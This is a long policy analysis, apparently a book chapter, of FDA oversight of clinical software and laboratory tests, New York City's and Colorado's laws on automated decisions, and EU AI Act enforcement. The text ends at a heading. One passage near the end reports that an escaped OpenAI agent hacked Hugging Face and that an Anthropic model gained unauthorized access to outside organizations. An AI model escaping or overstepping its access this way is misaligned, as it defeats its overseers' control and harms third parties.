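The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Under the new version, software that gives a single answer still fails the third test. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, the agency says it will not enforce the law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for comments first, which is unusual for a change of this size.

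One example is a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. It reads no images or signals, uses ordinary medical information and gives its score to a doctor, who has time to check the basis for it. Its one problem is that it gives a single number, but the FDA still leaves it alone.

If the same program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, a doctor who has to act at once may not have time to question the score, so the program fails the fourth test and the FDA regulates it. The table gives three more of the agency's examples.

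| Software for health professionals | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a patient | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis | Passes all four tests |
| Scores long-term heart risk | Device, but left alone | Gives one answer |
| Scores heart risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Too little time to check |
| Scores long-term heart risk, using genetic data of unproven relevance | Regulated device | Unsuitable data |
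| Sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Regulated device | Gives a diagnosis and demands urgent action |

The line is less firm than the table suggests. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, an official says that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth test. The maker also has to judge whether only one answer is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples of software it will leave alone recommends a specific antibiotic, and two competent doctors could easily disagree about that choice.

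Sepsis alarms show why it matters which software counts as a medical device. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested an alarm that Epic, a maker of hospital records software, had supplied to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in the study. The evaluation came years after the alarm had spread, from a hospital that happened to have the data and staff to do it. The following year, the FDA made clear that it considers such alarms devices.

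### What this means for a language model

The guidance has no separate standard for generative AI. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one of the methods a maker might describe to doctors. When asked about large language models at the town hall, the official said such models may pass the fourth test if they sufficiently enable a doctor to review the basis for a recommendation.

That favors systems that find the relevant clinical guideline, quote it and show how the patient's record matches it, which could plausibly pass. A model that answers from its training alone would struggle, because the FDA wants makers to describe the data behind a recommendation and the studies that validated it. The model could write an explanation afterwards, but even a convincing one may not be the actual basis for its answer. The FDA suggests that some makers test whether doctors can review the output, but recommends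 no particular method.

The exemption for decision-support software does not cover software that advises patients, though some of that software falls under the FDA's other lenient policies. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that consumer AI tools were spreading while no regulated medical device on the market used generative AI. Any generative tool that doctors were using to make decisions was therefore exempt, left alone by the FDA, or illegal, and outsiders could not easily tell which.

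The FDA treats single answers from medical software as violations that it will not pursue. This gave companies what they wanted, and the agency kept its reading of the statute. It had taken the same position on laboratory tests for decades.

### Laboratory tests under decades of leniency

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and performs. A hospital might create one for a rare genetic disease that no company sells a kit for. The FDA held that these tests had been devices since Congress passed the modern device law in 1976, but that it would generally not enforce the device requirements. Early tests were mostly simple and local. By 2024 the FDA estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 of them, including genetic tests that companies marketed to doctors nationwide.

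Under a 1988 law, the agency that runs Medicare inspects laboratories and checks the quality of their work, but it does not check before a test goes on sale whether the results are useful for assessing a patient's health.

Some harm occurred in that gap. Theranos sold blood tests run on its own machines and in 2016 had to void two years of results from them. The FDA had objected to one of its blood-collection devices, but the laboratory inspectors found many of the worst problems, after patients had received results. In 2022 the New York Times reported that positive results from prenatal blood tests for several very rare conditions were wrong about 85% of the time. Some women considered ending pregnancies because of such results. Even a test that seems extremely accurate can produce mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. If a condition affects one pregnancy in 4,000, a test that catches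 90% of cases and wrongly flags one healthy pregnancy in 1,000 would, over 40,000 pregnancies, find nine real cases and raise about 40 false alarms.

There is also evidence that leniency did good. A 2018 comparison in JAMA Oncology found that laboratories' own tests for three cancer genes and FDA-approved ones were both more than 97% accurate, though the laboratories knew someone was checking their work. The coronavirus pandemic was a rough test of leniency. In February 2020 the FDA's emergency procedures required laboratories to get authorization for coronavirus tests. The government's own test was faulty, and laboratories that could have offered their own had to wait until the agency relaxed the requirement at the end of the month. But when the FDA later examined 125 requests for authorization from laboratories, it found problems with the design or validation of 82 of the tests.

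So oversight could catch bad tests, but it could also be dangerously slow. Nobody can calculate the total harm during the years of lenient enforcement because laboratories, unlike device makers, did not have to report their tests or failures to the FDA.

### Ten words

The FDA tried to end this leniency with guidance before it tried a rule. In 2014 it proposed to phase in requirements according to risk. The laboratories' trade association hired two prominent constitutional lawyers, Tribe and Clement (2015), who argued that the tests were medical services and that the FDA was using guidance to avoid assessing the costs. The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association also asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. The FDA shelved it after the 2016 election. A bill that would have given the agency explicit power over the tests failed in Congress in 2022.

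The FDA proposed a rule in October 2023 and published the final version on May 6, 2024, according to the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*. The rule added ten words to the regulation's definition of diagnostic products, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The agency also planned to end its general leniency in stages over four years. It put the cost at roughly $1.3 billion a year and the benefit to patients at roughly $3.5 billion, with very wide ranges for both.

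The FDA planned to let many tests already on sale stay on the market without its review. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and a testing company sued anyway on May 29, and a second group of plaintiffs sued later.

### What the judge decided

On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas vacated the whole rule, weeks before the first deadline for laboratories, as Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust* notes. Jordan applied *Loper Bright* and interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025).

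The main argument was about the word "device", which the statute defines with a list of things, such as an instrument, a machine or an implant, ending with any "similar or related article". Jordan read this to mean physical products, whereas a laboratory test is a service in which trained people use products to produce information for a doctor. The government had argued in the FDA's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that the reagents, instruments and instructions together form a test system, which is a device whoever makes it. Jordan accepted that the FDA can regulate the reagents and instruments, but not the service that uses them.

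Jordan also relied on the fact that Congress had regulated laboratories under a separate law, first passed in 1967 and greatly expanded in 1988, which a different agency enforces. He added that Congress had repeatedly considered bills on laboratory tests without giving the FDA the power it claimed. Jordan concluded that the FDA's position defied "bedrock principles of statutory interpretation, common sense, and longstanding industry practice".

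The FDA's leniency had helped create that practice. The agency's reading of the law implied that thousands of hospitals and laboratories had been violating it for decades with the government's knowledge, which is hard to persuade a judge of.

AABB, a blood-banking association that had opposed the rule, reports in *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) that the FDA did not appeal. In September 2025 the agency removed the ten words (Gonzalez, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, 2025). So only one trial judge has ruled on the question in this case. In principle the FDA could claim the same power in another court, but any laboratory it pursued would cite the Texas decision.

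### Would an earlier rule have survived?

The laboratories' victory looks like a warning against holding off enforcement for a long time. The FDA waited while a small practice grew into an industry with trade associations and famous lawyers, then lost the power it had been claiming. Whether an earlier rule would have fared better depends on which of the judge's reasons would have applied at the time.

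| | Rule in 1980 | Rule in 1997 | Rule in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Device" suggests a physical product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate law for laboratories | Yes, but limited | Yes | Yes |
| Established practice to disrupt | Little | Some | A great deal |
| Judges defer to the agency's reading | Sometimes | Usually, if the statute is ambiguous | No |

The legal challenge to the rule would have been weaker if the FDA had issued it in 1980. Even under *Loper Bright*, judges give more weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has held consistently. The FDA first publicly asserted its power over laboratory tests in the 1990s, too late for its interpretation to get that extra weight.

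Still, challengers could have made the same argument from the word "device" in 1980, and Jordan gave that argument the most weight. Deference didn't guarantee success either. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), under the older doctrine that was more favorable to agencies, the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco after the agency had told Congress for decades that it could not. The FDA had a better history with laboratory tests, since it had claimed the power to regulate them and declined to use it, but it could quite possibly have lost in the 1990s.

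However, an earlier loss in court would have done less harm. Congress would have learned sooner that patients were unprotected, and laboratories would have had less to defend. The FDA's leniency kept the question out of court because laboratories it left alone had nothing to sue over, and *Heckler*, another FDA case, stops most patients from challenging the leniency.

The FDA's unused claim to authority over laboratory tests was also useful to it. In 2019 it sent a warning letter to Inova, a hospital group in Virginia, over genetic tests that predicted how patients would respond to drugs, and Inova stopped offering them. A laboratory had good reason to comply while it was uncertain who would win in court, but the 2024 rule gave the whole industry a reason to sue. An agency that doubts its authority may therefore achieve more with selective warnings than with a rule, although warnings protect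 only the patients of laboratories it happens to notice.

A narrower rule might not have helped. The FDA had already narrowed this one by promising leniency for older tests, but a judge considers the power an agency claims, even if the agency plans to use it sparingly.

### Whether the same could happen with AI

The FDA's authority over software looks safer than its authority over laboratory tests. When Congress exempted five kinds of software in 2016, it implied that other medical software can be a device, even though software is hardly a physical article. Congress never did anything comparable for those tests. The Texas ruling may still leave some software outside the FDA's authority. The FDA regulates software that a company sells for finding disease-causing variants in genetic data, but a laboratory that writes the same program for use only within its own test could argue that the program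 is part of a service.

Generative AI raises a harder version of the question. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it described as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper expressly did not address whether the agency's current powers would allow the approaches it discussed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, on subjects including AI agents and a review of a system's "competency" before sale. Licensing boards judge doctors on competency, and some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over systems able to perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Medicine is a service that states license, so a company could use much of the laboratories' argument.

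RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking systems by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong answer would do, but insists that the framework exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA has asked these questions while no regulated generative device is on the market, a much earlier stage than when it tried to settle its power over laboratory tests. But doctors and patients already use unregulated AI tools, and each year of leniency gives the tools' makers more established practice to cite if the agency later writes a rule.

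## Two laws on automated decisions: New York City and Colorado

While the FDA was leaving most AI software for doctors alone, New York City and Colorado passed laws on automated decisions. New York City's 2021 law covered hiring software. It took effect, but the city barely enforced it. Colorado's 2024 law was much broader, but it never took effect because the state postponed it and then replaced it weeks before it was due to start.

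### What a New York employer has to do

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

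The law sets no passing score. According to the city's FAQ, an employer need not act on a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The theory was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would buy fairer tools to avoid embarrassment.

New York City's hiring law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In a 2022 draft schedule, the city proposed first-violation penalties of $375 under the hiring law and $1,500 under its ban on selling foie gras.

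### The impact ratio

The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. The result is the impact ratio, the same measure that lenders call the adverse impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is

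0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and for combinations of race and sex.

The method leaves out people whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. Suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex and ten of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate would be 50 out of 140, and their ratio would fall to 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues calculated from 116 published audits that missing applicants could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

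Another problem with audits of tools that give scores is that auditors count how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. If a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median, the women's published ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, the women's real ratio is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the audits for relying on measures that don't match how employers use the tools.

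### How the final rules narrowed the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. It published drafts in September and December 2022, held a hearing on each, and issued the final version in April 2023. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but the department did not start enforcing it until July 5.

The City Council had covered tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The department decided that a tool does this only if the employer does one of three things:

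- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way

The September draft also covered using the output to "modify" such a conclusion, but the department dropped that word in December. A manager who moves an applicant from third place to sixth after seeing a low score has modified a ranking but arguably not overruled it.

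The weight test has odd results. An employer that gives a tool's score, work history and a written test one-third of the weight each is not covered by the law, because the score doesn't outweigh the other factors. An employer that gives the score 20% and eight other factors 10% each is covered, although the score matters less.

The final version also dropped a condition that would have limited the law to models refined with training and testing data. That change worked against employers, because it brought more kinds of software under the law. But the narrower reading of "substantially assist" matters more, because two employers can use the same product and have different duties, depending on facts that only each employer knows.

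### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect employers of hourly workers.

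These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posts nothing might have no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses one, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell which of these is true. When they wrote to the employers to check their findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

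The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then did not post the audit. One employer in New York had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the students started looking.

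Employers have reason not to post a bad ratio, because it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more than the city's penalties. Employers with good results don't face this risk, so the public sees mostly good results.

The number of audits later grew slightly. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software scores people.

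### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that offers bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the supposed victim to complain to the employer. They add that the department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

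The department had also checked 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data behind the results. The department had not used its own workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than follow up complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for any. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

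### The text or the enforcement?

Wright and colleagues mainly blame the law's design. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the department, in their view, has no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller's office said the department had that power but rarely used it. The law's text supports the comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation without a prior complaint.

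Weak enforcement explains part of the problem. The 17 potential violations were in documents that companies had already published, so the law's vague scope didn't prevent anyone from finding them. A complaint system was also a poor way to detect violations, because a rejected applicant can't know how much weight an employer gave to a score.

But a more active department would still have struggled with employers that posted nothing, because to prove a violation it would have to reconstruct how managers used the score, possibly job by job. Bank examiners can ask for this kind of evidence on a routine visit, but New York has no examiners for hiring software. Those visits are largely why lenders test their models for bias.

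The penalties don't make up for this. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for an unaudited tool at $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying the full amount would expect to lose about $5,500 a year. If an audit cost more than that, skipping it would be cheaper, even before counting the risk that the audit's results would lead to a lawsuit.

The law's text and its enforcement were both at fault, so fixing only one would have achieved just part of what the Council wanted. The Council could have made enforcement much easier with a modest change to the text, requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then have been a violation, and the department could have found violators from a list. The city currently keeps no public collection of the audits.

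Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Lina Khan, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. The city already has a law on hiring tools, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

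Levine has less freedom to act against "unconscionable" business practices. WilmerHale notes that the department can't challenge them until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking. A bill introduced in the City Council on November 12, 2026, with Levine's support, would let the department bring such cases sooner.

### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a large part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, education and similar matters. Companies that built or used them had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. Employers and other users also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact, review it every year and disclose what they learned about discrimination, according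 to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 has to publish the number but does not have to change the tool or stop using it. Colorado's act would have required an employer that found a problem to take reasonable steps to fix the tool, though the act set no minimum ratio.

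Supporters had a good argument for putting the duty on companies. An applicant who sees only their own rejection can't tell whether a tool rejects people like them more often, but the company can check thousands of decisions before anyone gets hurt. A system's builder also knows things about it that an employer or landlord can't find out.

Opponents objected to the cost and the uncertainty. Employers found the paperwork onerous, and small companies could not know how much care was "reasonable" until the attorney general sued someone. Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and called for revisions before it took effect.

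### A postponement, a lawsuit and a promise

The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their 2025 session, then postponed it to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump's order against state AI laws made the act a federal target.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law, claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) lists four constitutional claims, based on the right to free speech, the limits on states' power to burden interstate trade, due process and equal protection.

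Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened in a suit against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It objected on equal protection grounds that the act made companies prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting some forms of discrimination meant to advance "diversity". In its court filing, it argued that developers would have to discriminate by race and sex to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

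That last argument goes too far, because a company can often reduce a disparity without looking at anyone's race, as Earnest did when it dropped its college variable. The exemption was harder to defend, because it treated similar conduct differently depending on its purpose. Colorado replaced the act before any court decided these claims.

After xAI sued, Weiser said he would not enforce the original act over the summer while the state prepared to switch to a new one, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. His promise gave companies little reason to prepare for June 30, even if the rewrite had stalled.

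### What Colorado removed and what it kept

The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 9, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14, so the 2024 act never applied to anyone. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the bill followed the recommendations of a bipartisan committee set up amid worries about overregulating AI.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 law |
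|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Assess each system's impact | Yes | Removed |
| Tell people about the use of an automated tool | Yes | Kept, in revised form |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Kept, in revised form |
| Let people correct wrong data and ask for human review | Yes | Kept, in revised form |

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the change as a shift from broad governance to specific consumer rights. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" an important decision, which National Law Review (2026) takes to mean that the tool plays a meaningful role. Colorado's law would probably cover an employer that gives a tool's score one-third of the weight, though New York's law does not.

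The new law helps people rejected by a tool because of an error. If a landlord's software attributes another person's eviction to an applicant, the applicant can learn why they were turned down, correct the record and ask a person to review the decision. Lenders have had to give such reasons for decades, but most employers and landlords have not.

Colorado's newer law requires explanations but does much less about bias. Suppose a tool accepts 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7. Every rejected person could receive an accurate explanation without learning about the gap. The 2024 act would have required the company to look for such gaps. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, but someone has to suspect it before using them. New York City's law produces figures on groups but gives rejected applicants no explanation.

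SB 26-189 applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law. After the rewrite, the FTC still claimed in its July proposal on AI accuracy that Colorado's law conflicts with federal law.

The attorney general must also write rules by the same date, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* (2026). The meaning of "materially influences" is an obvious subject for those rules. In New York, employers and software companies had their chance to narrow the law during rulemaking.

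### How far the lessons apply to agencies

Some of Colorado's experience applies only to legislatures. Colorado could repeal its main duty within days of a vote, while an agency would need another rulemaking to do the same. xAI could challenge Colorado's act only on constitutional grounds, whereas a company suing a federal agency can also argue that Congress never authorized the rule or that the agency skipped a required step. Opponents used such arguments to defeat the FTC's subscription rule and the FDA's rule on laboratory tests.

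A long wait before taking effect would hurt an agency's rule too. Colorado gave companies almost two years to prepare, which is reasonable for a complicated duty, but during that time opponents lobbied and a new president who opposed the act took office. By the time the act was due to start, no one could point to a person it had helped. The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics was just as vulnerable, because it had not protected any investor when new leaders withdrew it.

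New York's experience applies more directly, because an agency adopted the narrow definition through ordinary notice and comment. Comments helped the department fix mistakes, such as an unclear test of the auditor's independence. But they came largely from people who would benefit from a narrower rule, and job applicants are hard to organize. An agency that lets companies judge whether a rule covers them should expect many to decide that it doesn't, and it needs some way to check.

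Both laws also left officials wide discretion. New York's department chose to wait for complaints, and Colorado's attorney general promised not to enforce an act that was still law. But a law nobody enforces is easier to revive than one the legislature has repealed. Levine can order audit checks at any time under the law his predecessors neglected, whereas a future Colorado attorney general who wants companies to test their systems for discrimination would have to ask the legislature to restore that duty.

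## The EU AI Act: binding duties with postponed enforcement

Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it before it took effect. The European Union also postponed a large part of its AI Act days before a deadline, but kept the duties and set new dates for them. The Act already delayed fines for makers of large AI models until a year after they had to start complying.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, check training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. A separate chapter covers "general-purpose" models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini,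 which can do many kinds of tasks.

The current dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note its staff updated in October 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
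| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

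### A year of duties without fines

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document each new model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

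The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only on August 2, 2026. A fine can reach 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

The year without fines was not forbearance in Holland's sense, because the Commission had no penalty to withhold. The Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for general-purpose models, so no national regulator could step in as Massachusetts did when the CFPB retreated. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU, describes supervision that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

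In the deterrence model, a company that faces no penalty has no financial reason to comply. Model makers therefore had a reason to be ready by August 2026 but much less reason before then. Delaying enforcement was still sensible, because the Commission published its main explanation of how to comply only three weeks before the duties began.

### What signing the code was worth

On July 10, 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how makers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most powerful models.

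The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

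The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing describes what companies gained:

- A signatory that did not carry out every commitment straight away would count as acting in good faith, and the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, would help it comply.
- For signatories, the Commission would focus on checking whether they followed the code.
- A company that did not sign would have to show by other means that it complied, and could expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

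The law firm William Fry objected in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this could create a two-tier system, with a year's protection for signatories and none for others. The Commission could not fine anyone during that year, which weakens the objection. The lasting difference is the extra scrutiny of companies that refused to sign. This scrutiny is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it also pressures companies to sign a code that the Commission calls voluntary.

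Signing the code does not protect a company from fines. Only a formal technical standard can create a legal presumption that a company complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, though. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission could change its enforcement policy almost as easily.

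### Did companies change before they could be fined?

Supporters of binding rules cannot use the best-known safety documents as evidence that companies comply once a duty is law, even without a penalty, because companies wrote them too early. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three describe how the company tests models for dangerous abilities, and they appeared more than a year before the Act's duties for model makers began.

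xAI is a more interesting case. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticized it publicly. It signed the code's safety chapter around the end of that month. On August 20 it published a model card for Grok 4, which described its safety tests, and a finished version of its risk management framework, about three months later than it had promised. The timing fits the idea that the Act prompted xAI, but embarrassment explains it equally well. Grok 4 was also already on the market when the duties began, so the Act gave xAI until 2027 to comply for that model.

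Later documents are harder to interpret because California began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks in January 2026.

Summaries of training material are a better test of the claim, since companies had little reason to publish them voluntarily, and this evidence goes against it. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the Commission's first letters on copyright went especially to companies that had skipped its voluntary talks or not published a summary. Some of those companies may have sold only older models, but others had probably ignored the duty for a year.

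Some changes would not be visible to the public, because signatories of the safety chapter send their risk frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and outsiders cannot see whether these improved. From the published documents, one can conclude at most that the Act may have sped up work companies were already doing, and that it did not get every company to disclose something it wanted to keep private.

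### Four months of enforcement

Just before the Commission gained its powers, an escaped OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, which is consistent with Benifei's complaint if the notice came after the post.

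The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. TIC's en la Web reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but companies can be fined for misleading answers. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that recalling a model was possible in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

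In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside testing and monitoring. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

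As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It appears to have opened no formal proceedings and imposed no fines, although Bloomberg reported that investigations of both companies could begin that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Iowa had already sued OpenAI in October over the Hugging Face hack. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X under an earlier digital law, the Digital Services Act. If it takes as long this time, a fine over the summer's incidents would not come before 2028.

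The Commission may also lose. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent was experimental. The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an attack on a real company goes beyond laboratory testing. It could also avoid the question by examining how the two companies manage the risks of models they already sell.

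Several groups, including the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, have urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, they point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own statements, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. This reliance on companies' statements deserves more criticism than the absence of fines after four months, because an office with 36 evaluators and more than 30 companies to question will have to accept much of what those companies tell it.

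### Why the high-risk duties moved

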